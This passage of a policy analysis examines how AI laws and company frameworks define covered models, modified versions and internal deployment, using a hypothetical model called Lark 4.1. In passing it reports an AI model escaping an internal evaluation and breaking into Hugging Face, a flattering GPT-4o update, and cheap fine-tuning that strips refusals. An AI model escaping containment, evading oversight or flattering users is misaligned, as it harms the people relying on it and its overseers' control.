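These ranges give Sacks some support, since a tenfold lower threshold would capture roughly twice as many models. But a few hundred models would cover far less than most of Silicon Valley, especially because one company often makes several of them. A revenue test would also exempt the smaller companies from most duties. The forecast may be too high, because Kumar and Manning had to rely on outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic has now said that people tend to overestimate the compute used for its models.

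They also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model whose training compute was within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would capture a steadier number of models, about 14 to 16 a year. It would keep up with growth in computing, but a developer would need to know the size of the world's largest run to tell whether its own model was covered, and companies rarely publish that figure. Like a fixed threshold, it could also miss a smaller run if better algorithms let that run match the largest one.

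### Other ways to choose what is covered

Regulators could define their scope by company, capability, a list or official decision instead of by compute. The table compares these options with compute on the five points a checkable definition must settle.

| Scope based on | Thing judged | Reference point | Threshold or event | Clock | Decider and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One model | Fixed number | Countable once the rules for counting are clear | Starts with a planned run | Developer, from its training logs |
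| Developer | Company and affiliates | Fixed revenue or spending | Countable | Previous calendar or financial year | Developer, from audited accounts |
| Capability score | One model with specified tools | Fixed score or an earlier model | Countable, but varies with elicitation | Starts after testing | Whoever runs the tests |
| Published list | Named model | None needed | Appearance on the list | Date of listing | Whoever keeps the list |
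| Regulator's designation | Named model | Criteria in the law | Official decision | Starts when the regulator acts | Regulator, with written reasons |

Covering developers instead of models would end the argument over Lark 4.1, because if Larkfield as a company were covered, it wouldn't matter whose compute went into which model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and suggested spending on AI research and development as one possible test for which developers to cover. Some of the risk also comes from company practices that affect all of a developer's models at once, such as how well it protects its weights or how freely it lets models work on its own systems.

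A rule based on developers still has to specify which of a company's models need an assessment, since a large developer may have dozens, including small ones that sort email. The rule could cover every model that the company makes available to customers or uses to do its research. Compliance with that rule could be checked, but it would cover many harmless models.

A revenue test can also miss dangerous companies. A startup could raise $5 billion, train a model as capable as any in the world and have no sales. Even a company that passes $500 million in sales in February doesn't count as a large developer until the following January. A spending test would catch the startup sooner. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further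 legislation.

California lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to address opposition, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). In November 2026, the governor's office recommended broader coverage. Its proposals, published in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies among the decisions California still has to make as it implements SB 53.

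A capability score comes closest to measuring what people worry about, and it would have covered Anthropic's frontier models regardless of their compute. But someone would first have to test every model to learn which ones score high enough to be covered. A short screening test could reduce that burden, but the developer would run it, and if it did a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities, the score would drop and the model would fall out of scope.

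A published list of covered models is the easiest kind of definition to check, because anyone can see whether Lark 4.1 is on it. It is also the easiest to get wrong, and if Lark 4.1 is missing, readers can't tell whether Larkfield ruled it out or forgot it. A list works better if the developer must include every model it has trained above some low threshold and give a reason for each one it exempts.

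Under designation, the regulator rather than the developer decides whether a model is covered. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark performance and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. But a designation can come months after a model's release, and the regulator is unlikely to know that a model exists if a company uses it only internally.

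American lawmakers have been reluctant to give regulators this much discretion. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, according to the California Legislature's text of the bill. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a large developer, but lawmakers removed that power before the bill passed. New York may be more flexible, because its Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to use that authority to clarify how developers should count a teacher model's compute.

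### The case for keeping compute

Despite its objections to compute thresholds, Epoch AI doesn't conclude that governments should abandon them. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterward, and the figures are comparable between companies. Epoch AI also expects frontier capabilities to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. On this view, a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look, not predict how capable they will be.

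Anthropic's disclosure weakens the point about the biggest spenders, at least for a threshold as high as 10^26 operations, but a compute threshold still gives more notice than any capability score can. A company that plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations knows on the first day that it will need an assessment, and can prepare tests and security before there is anything dangerous to test.

Auditors can also check a compute count against the hardware used. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. A developer would have trouble hiding a run that large from someone with access to its records. But chips do more operations per second at lower precision, and the laws count every operation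 equally, so two runs that use the same chips for the same time can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that would make this kind of check much easier. Each AI company would log the chip-hours, chip type, purpose, model and data for every computing job. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they concede that a basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating. They think further audits could keep the error around 6%. That error wouldn't change the answer for a model like Lark 4.1, at 8.16 × 10^25 not counting its teacher. The log would also record which larger model Larkfield ran to produce the training data.

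Outsiders currently have no such figure. The reports that New York will require with each new frontier model include its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, and the regulator can decide what it must include, so New York could ask for compute totals without a new law.

It would also need a rule for teacher models. Counting every teacher's full training compute would cover too many models, because even a student small enough to run on a phone would be assigned the compute used to train its huge teacher. Some models are also trained unintentionally on other models' writing from the open internet. The abandoned New York clause avoided both problems by covering only deliberate distillation above a minimum cost. A similar clause could require developers to count a teacher's training compute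 whenever they deliberately use its outputs for more than a set share of a student's training data. Two reviewers with Larkfield's logs would then reach the same answer about Lark 4.1.

California has a chance to add such a clause. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invites the public to comment on all three. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still need to vote on any new definition.

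## When an updated model counts as a new one

People need to know whether an updated model counts as a new one before they can add up its training compute or look up its last assessment. This question comes up much more often than the launch of a completely new model, because developers retrain, shrink and reconfigure their models all the time. The March assessment may still apply if Larkfield's extra training produced a later version of Lark 4, but if it produced a new model, Larkfield is selling a model it never assessed.

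### Four meanings of "model"

"Model" can mean an exact set of weights, a product name, everything built from one pretraining run, or a set of weights plus its tools, filters and standing instructions. The table applies each meaning to some common changes. A quantized copy stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, usually with a small loss of ability. A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.

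| Change | Exact weights | Product name | Pretraining family | Weights, tools and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield fine-tunes Lark 4 and sells the result as Lark 4.1 | New | New | Same | New |
| Larkfield distills Lark 4 into a small model, Lark Mini | New | New | Depends on how training starts | New |
| Larkfield sells a quantized Lark 4 under the old name | New | Same | Same | New |
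| Larkfield retrains Lark 4 without telling anyone | New | Same | Same | New |
| A customer fine-tunes Lark 4 for its own app | New | Up to the customer | Same | New |
| Larkfield merges Lark 4 with a model from another pretraining run | New | Up to Larkfield | Two families | New |
| Larkfield gives Lark 4 a web browser | Same | Same | Same | New |

Defining a model by its exact weights is the easiest definition to apply, because it only requires checking whether two files match. But under this definition, every checkpoint and every quantized copy is a new model, and no developer could run a full set of tests on each.

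A product name is public, but the developer chooses it and can change the model without changing the name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI later wrote that the results of its standard tests and user trials had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Its release process had no test for flattery.

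A pretraining family is more stable, but perhaps too stable. If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, the two belong to the same family despite the wide gap in their scores.

Defining a model as its weights plus its tools and instructions comes closest to describing what could do harm, since the same weights can be used to suggest code in a chat window or to run it on a company's servers. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a similar problem in the EU's separate rules for AI systems, where a company can move a system into a stricter category just by using it in a new area. But developers edit instructions so often that, under this definition, they could create a new model every week.

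In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) concluded that no objective line separates a modified model from a new one. They proposed measuring how far a model's behavior has changed, or estimating this from proxies such as the compute and data used for the change. Comparing answers question by question can reveal changes that average scores don't show. If Lark 4 and Lark 4.1 each get 80 out of 100 questions right but miss entirely different ones, their averages are identical but their results differ on 40 questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for how much change makes a new model, because they considered that a policy and legal decision.

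A developer can avoid much of this if it identifies every version by its exact weights and setup, so that nobody confuses one with another, and uses a separate rule to decide which differences require a new assessment.

### "Substantially modified" in California

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

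The duty to report is a little better than a trigger the developer sets, because it depends on the modification itself. The attorney general could argue that a change was substantial even if the developer had decided otherwise, but a court would have little basis for judging that besides the developer's own criteria. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they aren't required to have a framework, so they may have no criteria at all.

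OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its framework under SB 53, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage covers models whose capabilities "materially change through further post-training", but applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. The framework also says OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, partly to determine whether a report needs updating. Neither passage lets a reader predict which updates will get a California report.

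It is also unclear whether the modified model must be the developer's own. The reporting clause refers to "an existing frontier model", while the clause on frameworks refers only to the developer's own models. Suppose Larkfield, which counts as a frontier developer because of its larger unreleased model, fine-tunes a rival's downloadable frontier model and sells the result. The reporting clause seems to apply, but Larkfield's framework wouldn't have to explain how the company decides such cases. A startup that had never trained a frontier model wouldn't have to report the same work, as in New York.

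Even a report that is clearly due may contain nothing new about risk. A large developer has to summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework, and if the framework didn't require a new one, the developer could apparently summarize the old one. If Lark 4.1 were over the compute threshold, Larkfield could publish on time and write that it still relied on its March results. This would carry some legal risk, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

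Anthropic used the same phrase in its proposal for transparency rules, which would have developers update a system card if they substantially modified the model. California's Department of Technology must review three definitions each year, but this one isn't among them, so the review may not help.

### One model for its whole life in Europe

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take nearly the opposite approach. They treat a model's life as beginning at the start of its large pretraining run. If the provider changes the model after that point, before or after release, it still counts as the same model, so Lark 4 and Lark 4.1 count as one model. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

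It is harder to tell whether a distilled model counts as new. The Commission chose a broad definition because distillation, quantization and merging make it difficult to say where a model begins and ends. If Larkfield starts Lark Mini from a trimmed-down copy of Lark 4's weights, Lark Mini is probably still the same model as Lark 4. If Larkfield gives Lark Mini its own large pretraining run before training it on Lark 4's outputs, it seems to be a separate model. A model made by merging two others with separate pretraining runs would have two starting points, and the guidelines don't specify which one counts.

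The duty to assess risk lasts for a model's whole life, so developers can't use this broad definition to avoid new assessments by endlessly updating one model. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Examples include further post-training, new tools and an increase in the computing power used to run the model. If the cause is a deliberate change that the developer plans to release, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

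Lark 4.1 could therefore be the same model as Lark 4 and still need a new assessment before its July release. The developer compares the changed model with the explanation in its latest report, so a series of small updates can add up to a change that requires a new assessment. People can still disagree about what "materially" means.

The meaning of "model" in the Code also depends on the context. In a risk assessment, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. In a comparison between two models, it means a single version. Larkfield therefore can't assess the whole Lark 4 family by testing only a heavily filtered version, and it can't compare Lark 4.1 with a blend of earlier versions.

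### When another company does the modifying

The European Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

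Suppose Larkfield let customers download Lark 4, which took 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A customer would become a provider only if it used more than a third of that, or 1.6 × 10^25 operations, to modify the model. By the usual estimate (6 × weights × tokens), that means training all 200 billion weights on about 13 trillion tokens. A customer that fine-tuned Lark 4 on 100 million tokens would use 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or 0.00025% of the original total. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional. The Commission set the threshold mainly for the future, because it expects companies to use more compute for modifications over time.

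If a customer can't be expected to know how much compute Larkfield used and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23. Two customers could therefore each modify Lark 4 with 5 × 10^24 operations, and only the one that didn't know Lark 4's training compute would become a provider. Larkfield could turn more of its customers into regulated companies by keeping the figure secret.

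The rule also applies to each modifier separately. Three companies in a row could each add 30% to the compute used to make the model they received, and none would pass the one-third threshold, even though the final model would have taken more than twice as much compute as the original. Merging two downloaded models takes almost no training compute, so a company that merges them would never become a provider under this test.

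Customers often fine-tune a model by sending examples to the developer's servers instead of downloading the model. The customer chooses the data, but the developer does the training, stores the weights and runs the result. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. Larkfield would usually be responsible, because it controls the weights. It could hardly assess thousands of customers' versions separately, so before offering fine-tuning it would have to consider what customers could do with it.

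Larkfield may have to do much of this even if customers download the weights. The Commission argues that those who make large modifications should be responsible for them because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. It seems to follow that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. The Code supports this reading, since it requires developers' tests to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse a model and lists fine-tuning as one of the methods.

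If a modifier passes the threshold, its documentation duties cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, assess the risk and reduce it.

### How much a small modification can change

The one-third rule uses the share of compute as a proxy for how much a model has changed, but the evidence suggests that small shares can also change a model substantially. By Epoch AI's estimates, an outside company could have turned GPT-4o into the much stronger o1, or trained DeepSeek's R1-Zero from its base model, without passing the one-third threshold.

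A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples written to make it comply with harmful requests. This cost less than $0.20, and the resulting model answered almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, but to a lesser extent. The fine-tuning made dangerous information the model already had easier to get, rather than adding more. That matters just as much as adding it if an earlier assessment relied on the model's refusals.

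OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could add dangerous abilities before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in a programming environment. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas. This is reassuring about gpt-oss as of 2025, but someone with better methods or more data could make the models more capable.

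Ideally, a developer could guarantee that no fine-tune below a certain size would push a model past a danger threshold. It could then approve a whole class of updates in advance, as the AI Act already allows for some changes to high-risk AI systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for guaranteeing this for general-purpose models, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. They suggest experiments that would at least measure how a model's behavior changes with the size and type of modification.

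A threshold of one-third of training compute may be reasonable for deciding which company has to do the paperwork, but it would be a poor way for a developer to decide whether its own update needs an assessment, and the Commission doesn't use it for that.

### Relying on an earlier assessment

Repeating every test for every version would waste time better spent on the riskiest ones. The EU Code lets a developer do less if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, it can rely on the work it did for Opus.

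The developer first needs a "safe reference model". Under the European Commission's Code, this is normally a model that has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and whose Model Report has been submitted to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and is presumed to if it built the model. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment. This exception is generous, but it matters less each year because a new model can't be much more capable than its reference.

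The new model then has to meet three conditions, and the developer judges them separately for each risk. Lark 4.1 might meet all three for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Larkfield would have to consider, for example, whether two months of training on programming tasks had made it possible for Lark 4.1 to run a cyberattack that Lark 4 could only help plan.
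2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks of both general and risk-related abilities, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Larkfield advertised better programming scores, so it would have to argue that the gains were minor.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one. Lark 4.1's training on the outputs of a more capable model would be hard to explain away here.

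The benchmark condition is the most concrete, but checking it requires large tests. Suppose both versions have a true score of 60% on a test with 200 questions. If the two runs are independent, chance alone will produce gaps of up to about 10 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. With 2,000 questions, the range shrinks to about 3 points. A developer using the small test could find no significant difference and miss a real gain of several points. The Code calls for a wide safety margin for measurement errors, so an uncertain result should count against relying on the old assessment.

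If a model meets the conditions, its developer can skip independent external evaluation, the six-monthly update of the Model Report and the published summary. The developer must still explain in the Model Report how the model met each condition. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. The Code seems to prevent long chains in which each model relies on the one before it, because a model that hasn't had the full assessment wouldn't normally qualify as a reference model.

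OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a looser version of this idea. According to a footnote, if a model is below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from it "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This makes sense for a quantized copy, but OpenAI might have no reason to believe that a fine-tuned or distilled model is significantly more capable until it runs the tests that the footnote seems to make unnecessary. It is also unclear whether "safety measures" includes tests or only safeguards.

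The main text has a similar problem. One example of what it covers is incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Read literally, this example would exclude Lark 4.1, because Larkfield expected the model to get much better at programming. The framework's general rule would still cover Lark 4.1 if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addressed.

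OpenAI applies that general rule to updates of models already at the High level, which the footnote doesn't exempt. It expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it has already tested. Reusing them is sensible if the old safeguards report covers the risks of the new version. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology may work equally well on Lark 4 and Lark 4.1, but monitoring that could keep up with Lark 4's short programming tasks might fail when Lark 4.1 works alone for a day.

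A model released between Risk Reports needs its own analysis only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable". Otherwise, Anthropic relies on its earlier work. Unlike the EU's rule, this trigger has no benchmark condition, so a reader can't tell how close a new model came to meeting it.

### A new name without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. It told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems on a standard programming benchmark, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

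When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.1 with its best model, to which it added little. Critics could reasonably compare it with GPT-4o, the model it was replacing, and it was much better than GPT-4o in at least one area that matters for cyberattacks. Also, o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1's first release, so on the day of that release outsiders had no public assessment of o3 to rely on.

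OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but it may well have tested the model thoroughly, and it later published some safety results on a web page. The *Preparedness Framework*, which came out the day after GPT-4.1, commits OpenAI to evaluating "every frontier model" and publishing results for "major deployments". Under that wording, OpenAI could still decide that a model with a new name, a new price and much better programming ability was neither a frontier model nor a major deployment.

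Under SB 53, OpenAI would have less room to do this today, at least with models above the compute threshold. Each new model above it needs a report, even if the developer has already released a better one.

### The version tested and the version shipped

Even a developer that assesses every release may test slightly different weights from those it sells. In April 2025, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI now ran many of its safety tests on earlier versions of its models, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety and told the newspaper that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it released. Neither side published test scores that could have settled the dispute.

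Some of this gap exists because good tests take time. Under the European Commission's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If Larkfield keeps training during that time, the results will be for a version that is a month out of date. If it freezes the weights, it delays the release, and competitors may release their models first.

Early tests are still useful as a warning. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on August 7 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, weeks before it confirmed them. Waiting for the final weights would have left OpenAI less time to prepare safeguards. But a reassuring result from an early checkpoint is worth less than an alarming one, because later training can add the missing ability.

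Developers also deliberately test weights that differ from those they release. OpenAI aims to measure dangerous abilities with a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and acknowledges that this may require a separate variant of the model. Customers will never get that variant, but testing it gives a better idea of what someone could do after breaking the safeguards. To find out whether the safeguards work, testers need the version that customers will get, with the same filters and instructions.

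A rule that developers may test only the final weights would be too strict, and "basically identical" is too vague. A developer could instead name the exact checkpoint behind each result, list all later training, and rerun its automated tests on the final weights. If the scores rose by more than a preset margin, it would repeat the slower tests, such as those with human experts. Even this modest rule would have forced Larkfield to disclose that Lark 4.1 had undergone two months of reinforcement learning since the March assessment.

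The Code already requires some of this. A Model Report must describe the versions on the market, how their risks and safeguards differ, and how their test scores compare. The AI Office gets the full report, while the public gets at most a summary. If the report was accurate, an official could therefore notice that Larkfield had tested one checkpoint and sold another, but a customer probably couldn't.

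## What counts as deployment, including use only inside the company

Many of the duties in laws and company frameworks begin with deployment, but the texts differ on when deployment happens. For example, Larkfield's engineers used Lark 4.1 for six weeks before the company sold it to anyone. Any assessment required before deployment was due in June if that internal use counts as deployment, or in July if deployment means giving customers access.

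### Where each text draws the line

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. Use by the developer's own staff isn't deployment either, however many employees use the model.

The EU AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The company doesn't have to charge for it, so a free preview can qualify. According to the Act's preamble, a developer also places a model on the market by building it into a product that it sells. The preamble makes an exception for models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear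 whether this exception covers an AI company that uses one model to write the training code for the next. The preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the exception may not cover these models, which matter most for this report.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, based mainly on where the model runs. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described the stages in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in an isolated environment. Internal deployment begins when employees use it for real work outside that environment, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Because a model leaves isolation on a specific date, a reviewer with OpenAI's records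 could check whether the safety review came first.

Anthropic's policy distinguishes "publicly deployed" from "internally deployed" models but defines neither term. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has made the risks manageable, before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. In September 2025, it said it was extending these reviews to large-scale internal deployments, but only for the levels that concern AI research, and it did not define "large-scale".

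The table follows one model from an early checkpoint to general release.

| Use of the model | SB 53 public report | EU market release | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Not due | No | Covered if OpenAI expects possible severe risk during development | Not covered |
| Test run in isolation | Not due | No | Covered if OpenAI expects possible severe risk during development | Probably not covered |
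| Everyday staff use | Not due | Probably not | Covers "significant" agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covered if Anthropic finds significantly greater risks |
| Autonomous research agents | Not due | Probably not | Covers "significant" agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covered if large-scale and fully autonomous |
| Trusted partners | Due, unless they mainly develop or evaluate the model | Yes, if supplied commercially in the EU | Covered | Unclear |
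| Public preview | Due | Yes, if offered in the EU | Covered | Covered |
| General release after a preview | Not due again unless substantially modified | Already released | Covered if the old reports no longer apply | Covered |

### Trusted partners and previews

Suppose Larkfield had given Lark 4.1 to 40 companies in June, charged them the normal price, and asked them to fill in a feedback form. Larkfield could call this an evaluation, in which case SB 53 wouldn't require a report until July. But the companies would be paying to use the model in their own work, so evaluation would hardly be the primary purpose. The contracts would help settle the question. A contract describes an evaluation if it pays a laboratory to look for weaknesses and forbids other uses, but not if it lets a bank put the model in its customer service.

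OpenAI limits some of its most powerful tools to vetted experts through two programs, Daybreak for cyber defense and Rosalind for the life sciences. 日本時事新聞 lists both among OpenAI's safeguards for external deployment, so a release to a small, vetted group still counts as external.

Anthropic's wording is less clear about a model that only vetted partners can use. Such a model isn't obviously "publicly deployed" and isn't "internally deployed", so the scope clause, read literally, could miss it. Anthropic's 2024 policy grouped internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users together, and required access controls and monitoring for all three instead of the intensive testing it required for general access. Anthropic could close the gap by defining "publicly deployed" as available to any users outside the company for purposes other than testing.

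If Larkfield offers a free preview to a few hundred Europeans in June, it places the model on the EU market then, and can't delay its duties by calling the release a preview. Because a model can have only one first release, neither SB 53 nor the EU's definition treats it as a new deployment when Larkfield opens the model to millions of people in July. Any new assessment would have to come from another rule, such as the EU Code's requirement to update a Model Report when something has undermined the case for accepting a model's risks.

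### Testing and the EU inquiry

The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic interrupted some of its internal testing and training after security problems of its own. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on pre-release models for several weeks.

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market,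 and some lawyers argue that this exempts such tests. On their reading, the Act would never cover a model that a company keeps for research, whatever the model did during a test.

The Commission has at least three possible replies:

- Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. This would mean little if the Act excluded all development. But it could still refer only to the development of models that the company goes on to sell.
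- If the version under test shared its large pretraining run with a model already sold in Europe, the two count as one model under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission could then argue that the testing didn't come before the model's release.
- The research exclusion doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an agent that was supposed to stay inside one.

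The second reply looks strongest, at least for a model that shares its pretraining with a product. It wouldn't work for a research model with its own pretraining run, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. The answer for a given incident could therefore depend on which pretraining run produced the weights, and the Commission would have to get that information from the developer.

### Internal use

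A rule that covered only models intended for release would miss some models that companies use internally. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic trains and evaluates many "exploratory versions" of models that it doesn't intend to release. The company said Model 2 was one of them, but its staff used it "heavily". The rule would also miss the main model in OpenAI's July incident, which was a research model that the company had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞.

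Anthropic's rule covers models based on their risks from misalignment and automated research, whether or not the company plans to release them. Anthropic may also voluntarily include other models in its reports, so a model's appearance in one doesn't prove the rule required it. If Anthropic starts using a covered model internally between reports, it promises to explain the decision in a later report and say whether the decision still looks reasonable.

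The rule leaves out the risk that an internal model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Access to such a model may extend beyond a few trusted employees, because developers also rely on contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. If contractors had this kind of access to a model available only inside the company, its weapons risk alone wouldn't require a Risk Report to cover it. SB 53 might not count this access as deployment either, because its definition excludes access given mainly for development, however many people have it.

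OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes among its covered deployments any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally". An agentic system is one that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools. It is unclear whether "frontier" means OpenAI's own best model or the best in the world. If a rival had already released something better, OpenAI might argue that its new internal agent didn't advance the frontier.

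Covering internal use also doesn't guarantee many safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that, at the High level, cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's three categories that requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement requires only security controls, such as protection against theft. Such a model would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could therefore take on much of the company's research without triggering the misalignment safeguards, if it stayed below High in cybersecurity.

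California regulates internal use even though it doesn't count as deployment. According to DLA Piper (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from a model's internal use, "including risks from a model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The law doesn't define "extensively" either. The developer sends summaries of any assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the public doesn't see these summaries.

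OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is supposed to meet these requirements, has narrower wording. It covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for risks that come from circumventing oversight. But California's law gives circumvention as just one example of a risk from internal use. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan an attack would create a catastrophic risk without the model evading anyone's control. OpenAI may deal with this under other policies, but the framework doesn't make clear which internal uses it covers.

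External safety tests may also finish only after a model is in broad use inside the company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said outside evaluators had finished testing for scheming, cyberattack skills and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal deployment. Another said its external tests ended only afterward.

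Even a report that covers internal models can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was meant to assess all the company's models, including those used only internally, but it concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's claims didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

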